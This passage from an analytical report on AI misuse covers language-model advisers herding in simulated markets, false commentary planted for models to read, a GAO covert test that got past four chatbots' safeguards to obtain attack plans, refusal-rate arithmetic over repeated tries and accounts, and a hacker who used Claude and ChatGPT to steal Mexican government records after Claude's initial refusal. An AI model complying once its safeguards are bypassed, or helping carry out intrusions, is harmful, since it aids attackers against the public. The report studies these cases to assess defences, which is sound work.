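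He also simulated past crises. Advisers managing 10% of the market deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, or 2.5 with the three changes in place. They did not deepen the slower decline of 2008, because they sold early and had begun to buy again before the lowest point.

These results are probably more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting losses. Kohli left out bargain hunters, who might buy when the advisers sell, and traders who might sell ahead of the advisers and worsen the losses. His finding that diverse providers help little depends on his assumption that the advisers' views mostly shift money between shares. If a false report led every model to predict a fall in the whole market, their clients would all sell even without a risk rule.

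### From simulated markets to real ones

Whether real markets face these dangers depends first on how much trading follows models' advice. Nobody seems to have a good figure for this. Surveys cited in Baldinger's *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (2026) found that 54–70% of investors had used AI for investment information or decisions. But these are shares of investors, not of trades, and many of those investors may have asked only one question. If 60% of small investors use a model, small investors make 20% of all trades, and one in ten of the users' trades follows the model's advice, the advice accounts for only 1.2% of trading. The 20% and one-in-ten figures are made up, and the true ones could be very different.

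Klement (2026), in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, judges that AI-driven investing doesn't yet make up a major share of market activity. Trading fell by about 6% during ChatGPT outages in 2023, which shows that some investors already relied on a model, but not that they were all getting the same advice or trading in the same direction.

When investors do act on similar advice, the advice may be good. Baldinger studied real trading records from a US investment platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Using the assistant shifted investment towards index funds, which spread money over many companies, by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual shares. The return that investors could expect to lose through poor diversification fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points. The shift towards index funds is also a kind of uniformity, but it left most of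 these investors less exposed to a mistake about any one company.

The simulations' largest omission is human checks. In the market that Ross and colleagues built, the language models traded directly, and nobody was there to ask why eight commentators all agreed. Informed traders in real markets often correct a mistake by buying the underpriced asset for profit, but no informed human trader could do so here. The asset also had no close substitutes whose prices might have exposed the error. Real markets, however, also have borrowed money and forced sales, which could make an error more costly.

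Human checks may be weak in practice. LBC's *Brits using AI to help them invest 'may not be protected'* reports on a survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of people aged 18–40 who own investments or are considering them. In the survey, 38% thought it fine to decide on the basis of AI-generated information alone, though 86% said they understood the need to check sources. People who understand that need may still not check, and a second model is a poor check if it draws on the same false report.

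Markets also have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. *Agentic Trading* (2026) points out that a halt gives information time to spread and may prevent panic selling. Ross and colleagues' simulation had no circuit breaker. Kohli's had one that stopped the advisers from pushing the market down further once it had fallen 7% in a day, but the worst falls were still sizeable. In the first error in Ross and colleagues' market, the true value rose to 120 and deceived traders kept the price too low. A breaker would do little about this error because it responds to sudden price movements, and the price had moved too little.

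*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* moves closer to real conditions by feeding decisions measured from language models into a simulated market and testing the controls that market rules require. None of the academic trading systems it rated had those controls, but this gap in the research designs doesn't show that banks or funds also leave them out.

### The European advisers' view

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) lists 11 features of AI that could create or worsen systemic risk. It ranks model uniformity third, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues wrote the report for the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors dangers to the financial system as a whole. They are members of the board's scientific advisory committee or work with it, and the report is advisory.

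They argue that institutions using the same few models may hold similar investments and react to news in similar ways. This isn't entirely new, since risk managers already learn from the same textbooks and four suppliers have more than half of the market for financial risk-management systems. The authors think AI could strengthen and speed up this herding, but they note that prices have usually recovered quickly after past flash crashes, the sudden falls that automated trading can cause.

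They also found limited use of AI in finance, but warned that their figures for banks were already out of date. In a regulators' survey from spring 2023, most EU banks were neither using AI for the purposes listed nor planning to do so soon. Asset managers used AI mainly to support human decisions. The few funds that advertised their use of AI had done no better or worse than their peers.

Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that existing regulatory tools are "likely sufficient" if regulators adjust them. They suggest higher capital and liquidity requirements where needed, broader and more frequent circuit breakers, and labels that tell customers when a product uses AI. But they also write that uniform models and concentrated providers may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework, which is hard to fully reconcile with the first conclusion. They extrapolate that first conclusion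 from conditions in autumn 2025 and acknowledge that later advances might call for a new approach.

None of their main proposals directly targets the rules that Kohli blames for simultaneous selling. Requiring firms to vary those rules would be fairly cheap in his model. Regulators would also have to treat each client's protection as part of a larger system, because a risk limit that is sensible for one person can be dangerous when everyone has the same one.

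### False information planted for models to read

Criminals can also exploit shared errors. Cecchetti and colleagues describe how someone could use AI to persuade many investors to take a position and then bet against them. The false commentary in Ross and colleagues' experiment suggests that an attacker could also mislead the models, which would then mislead investors. The attacker wouldn't have to bypass any safeguard against harmful requests, because the models would be answering honest questions from investors.

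Using models from several providers is a reasonable defence against a fault at one of them, but a weak one against false information that reaches them all. When Kohli gave false information to a provider serving 80% of the advisers, their trading pushed the market down by about 1.05%. The same error at one of ten equal-sized providers caused a fall of 0.19%. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2%, however evenly the providers shared the market. Kohli's changes to the advisers' trading and risk rules reduced that fall to 0.64%.

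People have manipulated markets with false news for centuries, so the important number is how much easier language models make this. The experiments don't measure it, because Ross and colleagues compared language models with noise traders, which ignore all information and so can't be deceived. A fairer comparison would give human traders the same false commentary and count how many sold.

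## The US government's test of four chatbots' safeguards

Someone who wants a chatbot's help planning a bombing normally has to bypass its safeguards, unlike someone who plants false news for models to read. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested the four most popular chatbots and got such help from all of them. They didn't measure how useful the help would be to an attacker, which affects the scale of misuse at least as much as whether a bypass exists.

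### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to examine how people could use commercially available AI to threaten national security or damage the economy. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), dated 16 October and made public on 18 November, reports the results. GAO tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO chose them because they were the four most used chatbots as of April 2026, based on surveys and web traffic. The investigators used the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

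GAO chose two scenarios with advice from experts: a bombing that would kill or injure many people, and a physical attack on the power grid that would damage the economy. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. The published results identify the chatbots only as A to D, so readers can't tell which one produced which plan. GAO also withheld its prompts. The companies didn't know about the tests while they were happening, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

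Every chatbot's safeguards activated, but the investigators got past them every time with well-known techniques. They needed less than 12 hours per chatbot to obtain information that could help someone carry out an attack. This may still have taken considerable effort, since FedScoop reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. If the investigators sent all of them within the 12 hours, they sent at least one every two and a half minutes on average.

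Account-level safeguards seem to have done little to stop the investigators. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

GAO checked the plans by doing its own research, visiting sites and consulting experts. Kevin Walsh, a GAO official, said in an interview produced by the agency that the experts had confirmed that the explosives would work and that the grid attack would have an effect. But one proposed date didn't match any scheduled event, some maps were wrong, and one chatbot's plan didn't account for physical barriers. An attacker who visited the site might well notice these errors, though each visit takes time and risks attracting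 attention. GAO changed some of its checks for safety reasons, didn't test every instruction and didn't carry out any attack.

### How the companies replied

Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). The company argued that the tests captured a single point in time, had too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between chatbots. GAO agreed with all three points. Anthropic also asked whether the test had shown any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that such a comparison, done under controlled conditions, would be worth having, but replied that its investigation hadn't set out to measure whether chatbots were faster.

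OpenAI complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. The objection is serious because the investigators did assemble the plans partly from other sources and their own experience, as MeriTalk confirms. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had still provided information someone could use in an attack. Both may be right, since a chatbot can supply something useful even if much of a plan's quality may come from the professional investigators who put it together.

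All four companies said they had improved their safeguards or were still doing so. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the test involved an older version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 of the responses under review. The model generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives.

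That is good evidence that the bypasses GAO used now work less well, but much weaker evidence that GAO would fail if it tried again. The investigators had adapted their requests when the older model refused, and a replay can't adapt to the new model's refusals. A better test would give the same investigators another 12 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

### How far the results reach

GAO needed only one success on each chatbot to prove that a bypass was possible, but estimating how often such attempts work takes many more trials. If the four tests are treated as a random sample, four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 100%. Each attempt was also a session of up to 12 hours by professional investigators, and a less patient user might give up after a few refusals. GAO notes that the time needed varies with the topic and the user's experience.

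Randomly assigning the chatbots to scenarios mainly stopped the investigators from choosing which company got the more alarming task. Each scenario had only two chatbots, too few for random assignment to make the groups comparable, as it would in a large experiment. Researchers therefore could not reliably separate the effect of the scenario from that of the chatbot.

GAO wrote that if its staff had been malicious and had carried out the plans, "we could have caused grave harm to the security and economy of the country". Hassan went further, concluding that a major AI-assisted attack will eventually happen unless Congress acts. But GAO also said that the success of a real attack would depend on more than the information the chatbots had supplied. An attacker still has to obtain what the plan calls for, avoid the police and keep their nerve. Homeland Security Newswire similarly calls the chatbot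 the first of several defences, most of which it considers unfinished. The test is strong evidence that the chatbot is a weak defence, but it wasn't designed to assess the other defences.

### A model compared with a web search

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the comparison that GAO left out, though for a different kind of task. In an experiment described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), people without scientific training wrote instructions for a virology laboratory procedure, some using leading models and others only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with a model (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

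The 4.7 figure compares odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so it doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 34% with a model, an uplift of 24 percentage points. If 30% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with a model would have been about 67%.

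Either would be a large uplift, though in writing instructions rather than following them. AISI scored the instructions on a ten-point scale and checked some of them in a laboratory. It is unknown whether a model helps as much with planning a bombing or an attack on the grid. The uplift may be smaller if more of the information needed is already easy to find, or larger if the hard part is assembling scattered facts into a plan, which models do well.

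GAO could have answered Anthropic's question by adding a second team that had only a search engine. Both teams would get the same scenario and the same 12 hours, and experts would grade the plans without knowing which team wrote them. If the plans were equally good, bypassing the safeguards would give attackers little extra help. If the search team needed three weeks to match what the chatbot team did in a day, the chatbot's main contribution would be speed, which matters most for attackers who would otherwise lose interest or run out of time.

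### The rising cost of a bypass

AISI had already bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, so GAO's four successes a few months later were no surprise. AISI also measured how much work a bypass took. For biological misuse, the expert time needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

Safeguards can improve a great deal, as measured by the time a bypass takes, even if every test ends in one. If a bypass first took an expert 15 minutes, a 40-fold increase would bring it to ten hours. That would deter many people who are merely curious, but it is still under the 12-hour upper figure GAO allowed for each chatbot.

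The 40-fold increase comes from a comparison of two models, which is too few to establish a trend, and AISI found that the strength of safeguards varied between models. The increase also applied only to certain kinds of request. Providers have put extra effort into biology, so safeguards against requests about bombings or the power grid may be weaker. GAO's result therefore doesn't contradict the 40-fold increase, or show that bypassing the biological safeguards takes less than 12 hours.

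The time experts take to bypass a safeguard is also a poor guide to how much effort later attackers need, because AISI's testers had to find a bypass themselves and a criminal may only have to copy one. GAO used techniques that were already common, which may be why it needed so little time.

Other testers have since had similar success. The network equipment company Cisco bypassed the biological safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Bypasses have probably become harder to find for the best-protected subjects, but the leading chatbots were still vulnerable in 2026.

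### Many tries and many accounts

Providers often describe a safeguard by its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model turns down. A rate of 99% sounds reassuring, but it describes a single request, and GAO sent one company's chatbot hundreds. If each try has the same independent chance *p* of success, then over *n* tries

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance that one try fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all of them do. The results differ widely for the same refusal rate:

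| Refusal rate | What the attacker can do | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 tries, then the provider closes the account | 9.6% |
| 99% | 10 tries on each of 2 accounts | 18% |
| 99% | 10 tries with each of 4 equally strict providers | 33% |
| 99% | 100 tries, on one account or spread over ten | 63% |
| 99% | 300 tries | 95% |
| 99.9% | 100 tries | 9.5% |

Closing an account after ten tries gives about as much protection as allowing 100 tries but making the model ten times less likely to comply with each one. Refusal training and filters reduce the chance that each try succeeds (*p*), while account monitoring and access limits reduce the number of tries (*n*). Monitoring may provide similar protection with less work if it reacts in time, because closing an account takes seconds and reducing *p* tenfold may take a provider months. In GAO's test, the only suspension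 came after the investigators had finished.

Attackers can undo much of this advantage by opening new accounts. Ten accounts with ten tries each give the same 63% as one account with a hundred, so the strength of a limit on tries depends on how well the provider can recognise a returning person. Identity checks help by making each new account slower or more expensive to open, but they don't help against an attacker who moves to a rival company unless the companies share information.

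Tries aren't independent, so the table's figures can be too low or too high. An attacker learns from refusals. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every try, the chance of at least one success is about 14% over ten tries and more than 99% over a hundred. This makes early detection more valuable than it would be if tries were independent. But a model might also always refuse one kind of request and always answer another, and then repeating a refused request achieves nothing.

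A plan also usually takes more than one answer. Suppose an attacker needs five separate pieces of help, asks for them one at a time, and has a 1% chance of success on each try. With 300 tries, the chance of getting all five is about 18%, compared with 95% if the attacker needs only one. GAO's success on all four chatbots suggests that its investigators had a much better than 1% chance per request, or that they needed less than a complete plan from each chatbot.

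Strict limits on tries also affect innocent people. If the filter wrongly flags one in a thousand requests, a hospital pharmacist who sends 50 a day will collect ten flags in about 200 days. If the provider closes accounts after ten flags in total, she will lose access to a model she may depend on for her work. If it closes them only after ten flags in one day, she will almost certainly never lose access, but an attacker can stay under the limit by making nine tries a day.

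Providers need longer records to catch slower attackers. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, even when customers use them through other companies, according to CyberScoop. The company wrote that it expected the value of Mythos-level abilities to motivate adversaries to get round its safeguards. Longer records let Anthropic link attempts that look unimportant individually, but customers must accept that it holds more of their data.

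### Holding back new models

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after GAO's results came out, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of its most advanced new models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how they are tested. The company will wait until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

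Reports differ on how much the pause covers. Business Today says it applies to some of Anthropic's frontier models, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* refers to new advanced models in general. A pause on general release doesn't rule out use by Anthropic's own staff or selected customers. Anthropic had already held back Mythos for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026).

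The same essay separately announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The delay is meant mainly to give Anthropic time to protect its models' parameters from theft and to improve alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and human values. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted it. An outside forecast in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A release pause could do more against misuse, since it would keep the model out of reach of criminals outside the company.

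Of the four layers of safeguard, Anthropic is using access limits to make up for filters it considers too weak. When it released Fable 5, it concentrated its new filters on cybersecurity, biological research and attempts to copy the model's abilities, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That list doesn't include bombings or physical attacks on the power grid, so better filters in the listed areas wouldn't necessarily have stopped GAO.

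Timing also affects how much a safeguard disrupts users. No hospital's records system or army's targeting software depends yet on a model that isn't on sale. Delaying a release mostly hurts Anthropic, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but existing customers keep the models they already use. Withdrawing a model after release is harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Fable 5 returned after the June suspension with extra limits to address the government's safety concerns. Its users had easily switched to other models, but they might have struggled to do so after relying on it for a year. If reliance does make unsafe models harder to withdraw, the best time to test their safeguards is before anyone depends on them.

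The pause leaves Anthropic's current models on the market and doesn't bind its competitors. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival could soon offer similar abilities with weaker filters. Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

How much the pause achieves also depends on the standard that ends it. A higher refusal rate would be a poor standard, for the reasons in the table. It would be better to require that bypasses take outside experts at least a set number of hours to find, and that monitoring stops the experts within a set number of tries. Anthropic is moving well over 100 technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and the monitoring work could matter most if its main weakness is slow detection.

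### Recognising an AI-enabled attack

GAO didn't carry out its plans, so the test can't show what an attack with a model's help would look like. The day before the date on GAO's report, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may happen.

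The predictions are falsifiable, unlike Hassan's "when, not if", which no number of years without an attack could contradict. They cover cyber, biological and chemical terrorism. GAO's scenarios were a bombing and a physical attack on the grid, so its test neither confirms nor refutes the predictions. Even a real bombing planned with a chatbot would fall outside their scope.

To test any such prediction, investigators would need to know what an attacker asked the chatbot, whether it refused at first, and which of its answers the attacker acted on. They would also need some idea of what the attacker could have done without it. Proof that the attacker used a chatbot isn't enough, because chatbots have more than a billion users and many criminals will have accounts for the same reasons as everyone else.

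Suppose police find 300 chats on an attacker's laptop, and the model refused in 290 of them. If the ten useful answers repeat a manual that is also on the laptop, the safeguards failed but the uplift was close to zero. If the attacker had tried and failed for a year, then succeeded two weeks after getting those answers, the case for uplift would be much stronger. A news report that the attacker "used AI" could describe either case.

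Evidence is also easier to find for models whose providers keep records. A provider can match activity on an attacker's account to the dates of the crime, but nobody keeps such records for a copy of an open-weight model on a private computer. Public evidence will therefore tend to understate the role of open-weight models. The same questions apply to the theft of Mexican government records, which was a real intrusion.

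## The theft of Mexican government records

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican government networks and copy hundreds of millions of records, according to the Israeli startup Gambit Security. Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible files while looking for signs of recent attacks. Investigators rarely have such detailed evidence of what an attacker asked a model and which answers they acted on. The conversations provide much less evidence of what the attacker could have done without a model.

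### Nine government bodies in under two months

Gambit published its first findings in late February 2026. The attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data over about a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026). Gambit's fuller report in April found that the campaign had continued until mid-February and traced preparations back to November, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026). The security company Trend Micro also found a server that the attacker had left exposed. Its *Vibe Hacking* uses conversations on that server to date the break-ins at six government bodies to between 27 December and 4 January, a holiday period when fewer staff were probably watching the networks.

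Early accounts listed at least ten victims, including a financial institution, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*. Gambit's April report lists nine. The table combines Gambit's figures, as SOCRadar reports them, with the responses the Los Angeles Times reported in February.

| Government body | What the attacker took or reached, according to Gambit | The body's response |
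|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records | Found no evidence of a breach in its access logs |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | None |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records | None |
| State of Jalisco | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach |
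| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter-card records | Had identified no breach in recent months |
| State of Michoacán | 2.28 million property records | None |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 bid records | Detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025 |
| State of Tamaulipas | The system that manages staff accounts | None |
| Mexico City health department | An email server | Not reported |

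Some of these denials have weaknesses. The water utility's statement does not cover January 2026, the month to which Dragos' *AI in the Breach* dates the intrusion. The tax authority based its denial on its access logs, but the attacker had asked Claude for help hiding evidence of the intrusion. The electoral institute might easily have missed the loss of 13,800 records, though Gambit estimates that the attacker could have reached tens of millions.

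Jalisco's denial is harder to reconcile with Gambit's account. The state said that only federal networks were affected, but according to Portnox, a company that sells network access controls, Gambit reported that the attacker controlled 37 of the state's 38 database servers.

Trend Micro had been tracking the same attacker independently, and its findings make it very likely that the campaign was real. Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, also examined more than 350 files from the Monterrey intrusion, though at Gambit's request. But nearly all the published evidence comes from the attacker's own files. A model's note that it has copied a database doesn't prove that it did, and there is no published account of anyone checking the stolen records against the originals, so the exact totals are less certain than the break-ins.

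### What the 195 million counts

Mexico has about 130 million people, so the attacker can't have stolen the identities of 195 million living residents. The Los Angeles Times' first report refers to taxpayer records. Its later article, *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers*, describes them as "195 million identities" taken from nine government systems. According to SOCRadar's breakdown, all 195 million came from the tax authority.

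The figure most likely counts entries in the authority's databases. A tax register lists companies as well as people, and it may include dead people or duplicate entries. Records can far outnumber people: the civil registry's total of 220 million would be roughly 24 for each of Mexico City's about 9 million residents. One person can have several birth, marriage and death records, and the registry presumably holds many old records too.

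The volume of data gives a rough idea of how much each record contained. The 150 gigabytes would average about 770 bytes per record if they held only the taxpayer records, or about 300 bytes if they held all the large sets of records in the table. Either size is enough for a name, a tax number and an address, but not for a scanned document or years of tax returns. These estimates could be too low if the attacker compressed the data or if the February figure left out later thefts.

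As far as the public accounts show, Gambit hasn't published the number of distinct people affected. The theft could still have affected most Mexican adults, but the 195 million figure doesn't prove it.

### What the models did

The attacker used Claude to find weaknesses, write and correct attack code, and run commands on government computers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sorted through information from 305 of the tax authority's servers and produced 2,597 reports on them. Claude refused at first but then complied, and attack code was running on a government server about 40 minutes after the first refusal. Claude continued to refuse some requests throughout the campaign.

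SOCRadar's figures show 1,088 prompts across the whole operation, in 34 sessions, which led to 5,317 commands. Most of the prompts must have come after Claude began to comply, so the figures don't support the later Los Angeles Times article's claim that the attackers needed more than 1,000 prompts to get past Claude's safeguards.

Researchers disagree about how much of the work to credit to the models. Gambit said that AI "functioned as the operational team", according to TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack*. Trend Micro found that the attacker used it mainly as an assistant, watched what it did, and interrupted when it went off course. Gambit estimated that Claude generated about 75% of the remote commands, but that figure doesn't show how closely the attacker directed it. If each instruction leads to about five commands, a model will generate most of the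 commands even under close direction.

Anthropic told Bloomberg, whose reporters wrote the February article in the Los Angeles Times, that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, but it didn't say when. If the investigation began with Gambit's findings, the bans probably came after the attacker had most of the records. Anthropic also said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that can disrupt misuse.

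OpenAI said that it had identified attempts by the attacker to break its rules, that its models had refused them, and that it had banned the accounts. This statement and Gambit's account of the 2,597 reports could both be true, though they seem to conflict, because OpenAI's statement covers only the attempts it identified. A request to summarise a server's settings looks much like ordinary IT work, so the models may have refused openly harmful requests but answered ones like this.

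Similar attacks continued after the bans. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a campaign against Mexican federal ministries and other organisations. Its operators also used language models, and its infrastructure was still active in June 2026. Unit 42 doesn't clearly establish whether the same person was behind it.

### Faster, or newly possible

Dragos gives the best evidence of uplift. The attacker's methods at the water utility were well known and publicly documented, but Claude cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours. It also recognised, within hours, that one server was connected to the systems that run the water supply. The attacker had previously shown no interest in such systems and no real knowledge of them. Claude tried to get into them but failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

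So the models provided some knowledge as well as speed. SOCRadar adds that the attacker asked for explanations of unfamiliar systems and that one operator could do the work of a team, though other accounts describe a small group. Portnox concludes that AI made nothing possible that was impossible before. This is true of attackers in general but may not be of this one. A skilled team could have done the same work by hand, but a single person might have managed only one or two of the nine intrusions, or given up.

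Speed can also raise an attacker's chance of success, depending on the victim. Suppose an agency has a 5% chance each day of noticing an intruder. An attacker who needs 30 days has a 21% chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs three days has an 86% chance. If a second agency never checks its network, both attackers succeed, and the faster one only gains time to attack someone else. If a third has closed every way in, both fail. A language model that shortened the attack from 30 days to three would therefore raise the chance of success by 65 percentage points against the first agency and would not change it against the other two.

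Attackers had stolen large amounts of Mexican government data before. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, the group Guacamaya took 6 terabytes from the army, 40 times the volume stolen in the campaign that Gambit describes. Federal auditors had already found failings in 18 of the army's 20 cybersecurity controls, according to Infobae's *El llamado de la ASF que alertó a Sedena de un ataque* (2022). In late January 2026, during the campaign in Gambit's account, a group called Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes from the tax authority and other bodies. The leak affected more than 36 million people, according to TV Azteca (2026). Volume is a poor measure of harm, since a few scanned documents can take up more space than thousands of names. But the army theft shows that attackers didn't need a chatbot to steal government records on a large scale.

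Most of the weaknesses at the nine bodies were ordinary. SOCRadar lists unpatched known flaws, systems too old to receive updates, reused passwords and networks with few internal barriers. Michoacán had stored about 2,000 users' passwords in plain text. The published accounts contain no sign that the attacker got in through a language model the agencies used, so the case isn't evidence that institutions give attackers more to exploit when they adopt models.

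The same attacker used the same models against all nine bodies, so comparing the results can show whether the victims' defences mattered, but not how much the models contributed. The thefts ranged from 8,500 business records at the water utility to hundreds of millions of personal records elsewhere. SOCRadar attributes the utility's smaller loss to better patching, maintenance and password handling. Some of the difference may instead be because a water utility holds less data of use to someone who wants government identities, but the comparison is still reasonable evidence that defences mattered.

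There is no matching comparison for the models, which would require a similar attacker to have targeted the same agencies without one. Chronus comes closest because it also reached the tax authority, but the comparison would require knowing its methods, how long it took and whether it used AI. The Mexican case therefore gives strong evidence that models made the work faster, but only a rough idea of how many records would have been safe without them.

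### Could prevention have worked?

Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said, "No amount of prevention investment would have made this attack impossible." Taken literally, this is almost certainly right, because no amount of spending makes a large network impossible to break into, but it is a poor argument against prevention.

Suppose better security had cut the attacker's chance of success at each of the nine bodies from 90% to 30%. The expected number of break-ins would fall from about eight to fewer than three. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one break-in would still be 96%. A government that judged its spending by whether an attack was still possible would conclude it had wasted the money, even though it had prevented two thirds of the expected break-ins.

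At the water utility, prevention did limit the damage. Gambit's own April report also weakens Simpson's claim. According to Portnox, the report concludes that standard security controls could have addressed all the underlying vulnerabilities. Portnox sells such controls, so it has a reason to emphasise that conclusion.

The attacker copied the data, and a backup can't make stolen records secret again. The most useful measures against theft are those that keep an intruder out, limit how far they can go, or detect them before they have copied much. Gambit has a commercial interest in arguing the opposite. It sells services that help organisations recover from attacks, and it announced $61 million in funding on the day its research came out. One of its investors argues in Kleiner Perkins' *Gambit* (2026) that the next dollar of security spending should go to resilience, because prevention matters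 but isn't enough. That would be good advice if the main danger were destruction. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* reports Simpson's point that the attacker could just as easily have erased the data, in which case a good backup would have helped a great deal.

### One database, most of a population

The tax authority lost so many records because it holds data on taxpayers across the whole country. A break-in of similar difficulty at Michoacán's state government yielded 2.28 million property records, and very little of the difference in size between the two thefts was due to the attacker's skill or the model's ability.

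If a country of 130 million people keeps everyone's records in a single database, one intrusion exposes everybody. If it divides the records equally among 32 states, one intrusion exposes about 4 million people. But an attacker who uses a model to break into nine state databases in the time that one used to take exposes about 37 million. Dividing the records still helps, but less than it did when each intrusion took weeks of skilled work. It helps even less if the states all run the same outdated software, because code written to attack one database may then work on the others. A central database can also be better protected, because a national agency can usually afford better security than 32 small ones, but only if it spends the money.

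Copies of a central database undo some of that advantage. Mexican law requires the electoral institute to share the full voter list with all political parties, to prevent fraud. Scientific American reported that in 2016 a copy with more than 93 million names, some of them duplicates, turned up unprotected on a cloud service. The institute's president suspected that one of the parties had put it there. Whoever found it didn't need to break into the institute or get help from a model.

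The number of records is also a poor measure of how badly the theft hurt people. SOCRadar reports that the attacker built a service that used the tax authority's live data to forge tax certificates, but there is no public count of the forgeries or of people who lost money to them. The 17,000 domestic violence records from Jalisco amount to fewer than one for every 10,000 taxpayer records, but they may be the most dangerous part of the theft, because a name and an address could be enough for an abuser to find someone who has moved away.

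## Anthropic's records of misuse of Claude

Gambit could reconstruct the Mexican thefts because the attacker had left conversations with Claude in public files. Anthropic can read many such conversations on its own service, and in 2025 and 2026 it published several reports on accounts it had banned for misuse. The reports cover hundreds of accounts, enough to look for patterns in what attackers want from a model. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish and is describing its own product.

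### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It covers only accounts with enough detail to classify what the user had done. Anthropic banned others for the same reason in that year, so the total is a poor measure of how common such misuse is.

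Anthropic summarized each account's activity and matched it to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different methods. An observation appears to be one method recorded once for one account, since accounts averaged 16.7 observations and the median account used 16 different methods. If so, someone who asked for malware once would count the same as someone who asked 500 times. The total is therefore not a count of attacks.

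Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to write malware. Including other attack tools brings the number to 574 (69%). The malware category is loose and includes scripts that manage accounts automatically. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between computers inside a network they had already entered, so most of the recorded misuse was preparation. The way accounts were selected may have raised the malware figure, because having Claude write code leaves a clearer record than asking it a few vague questions, which may leave too little to classify.

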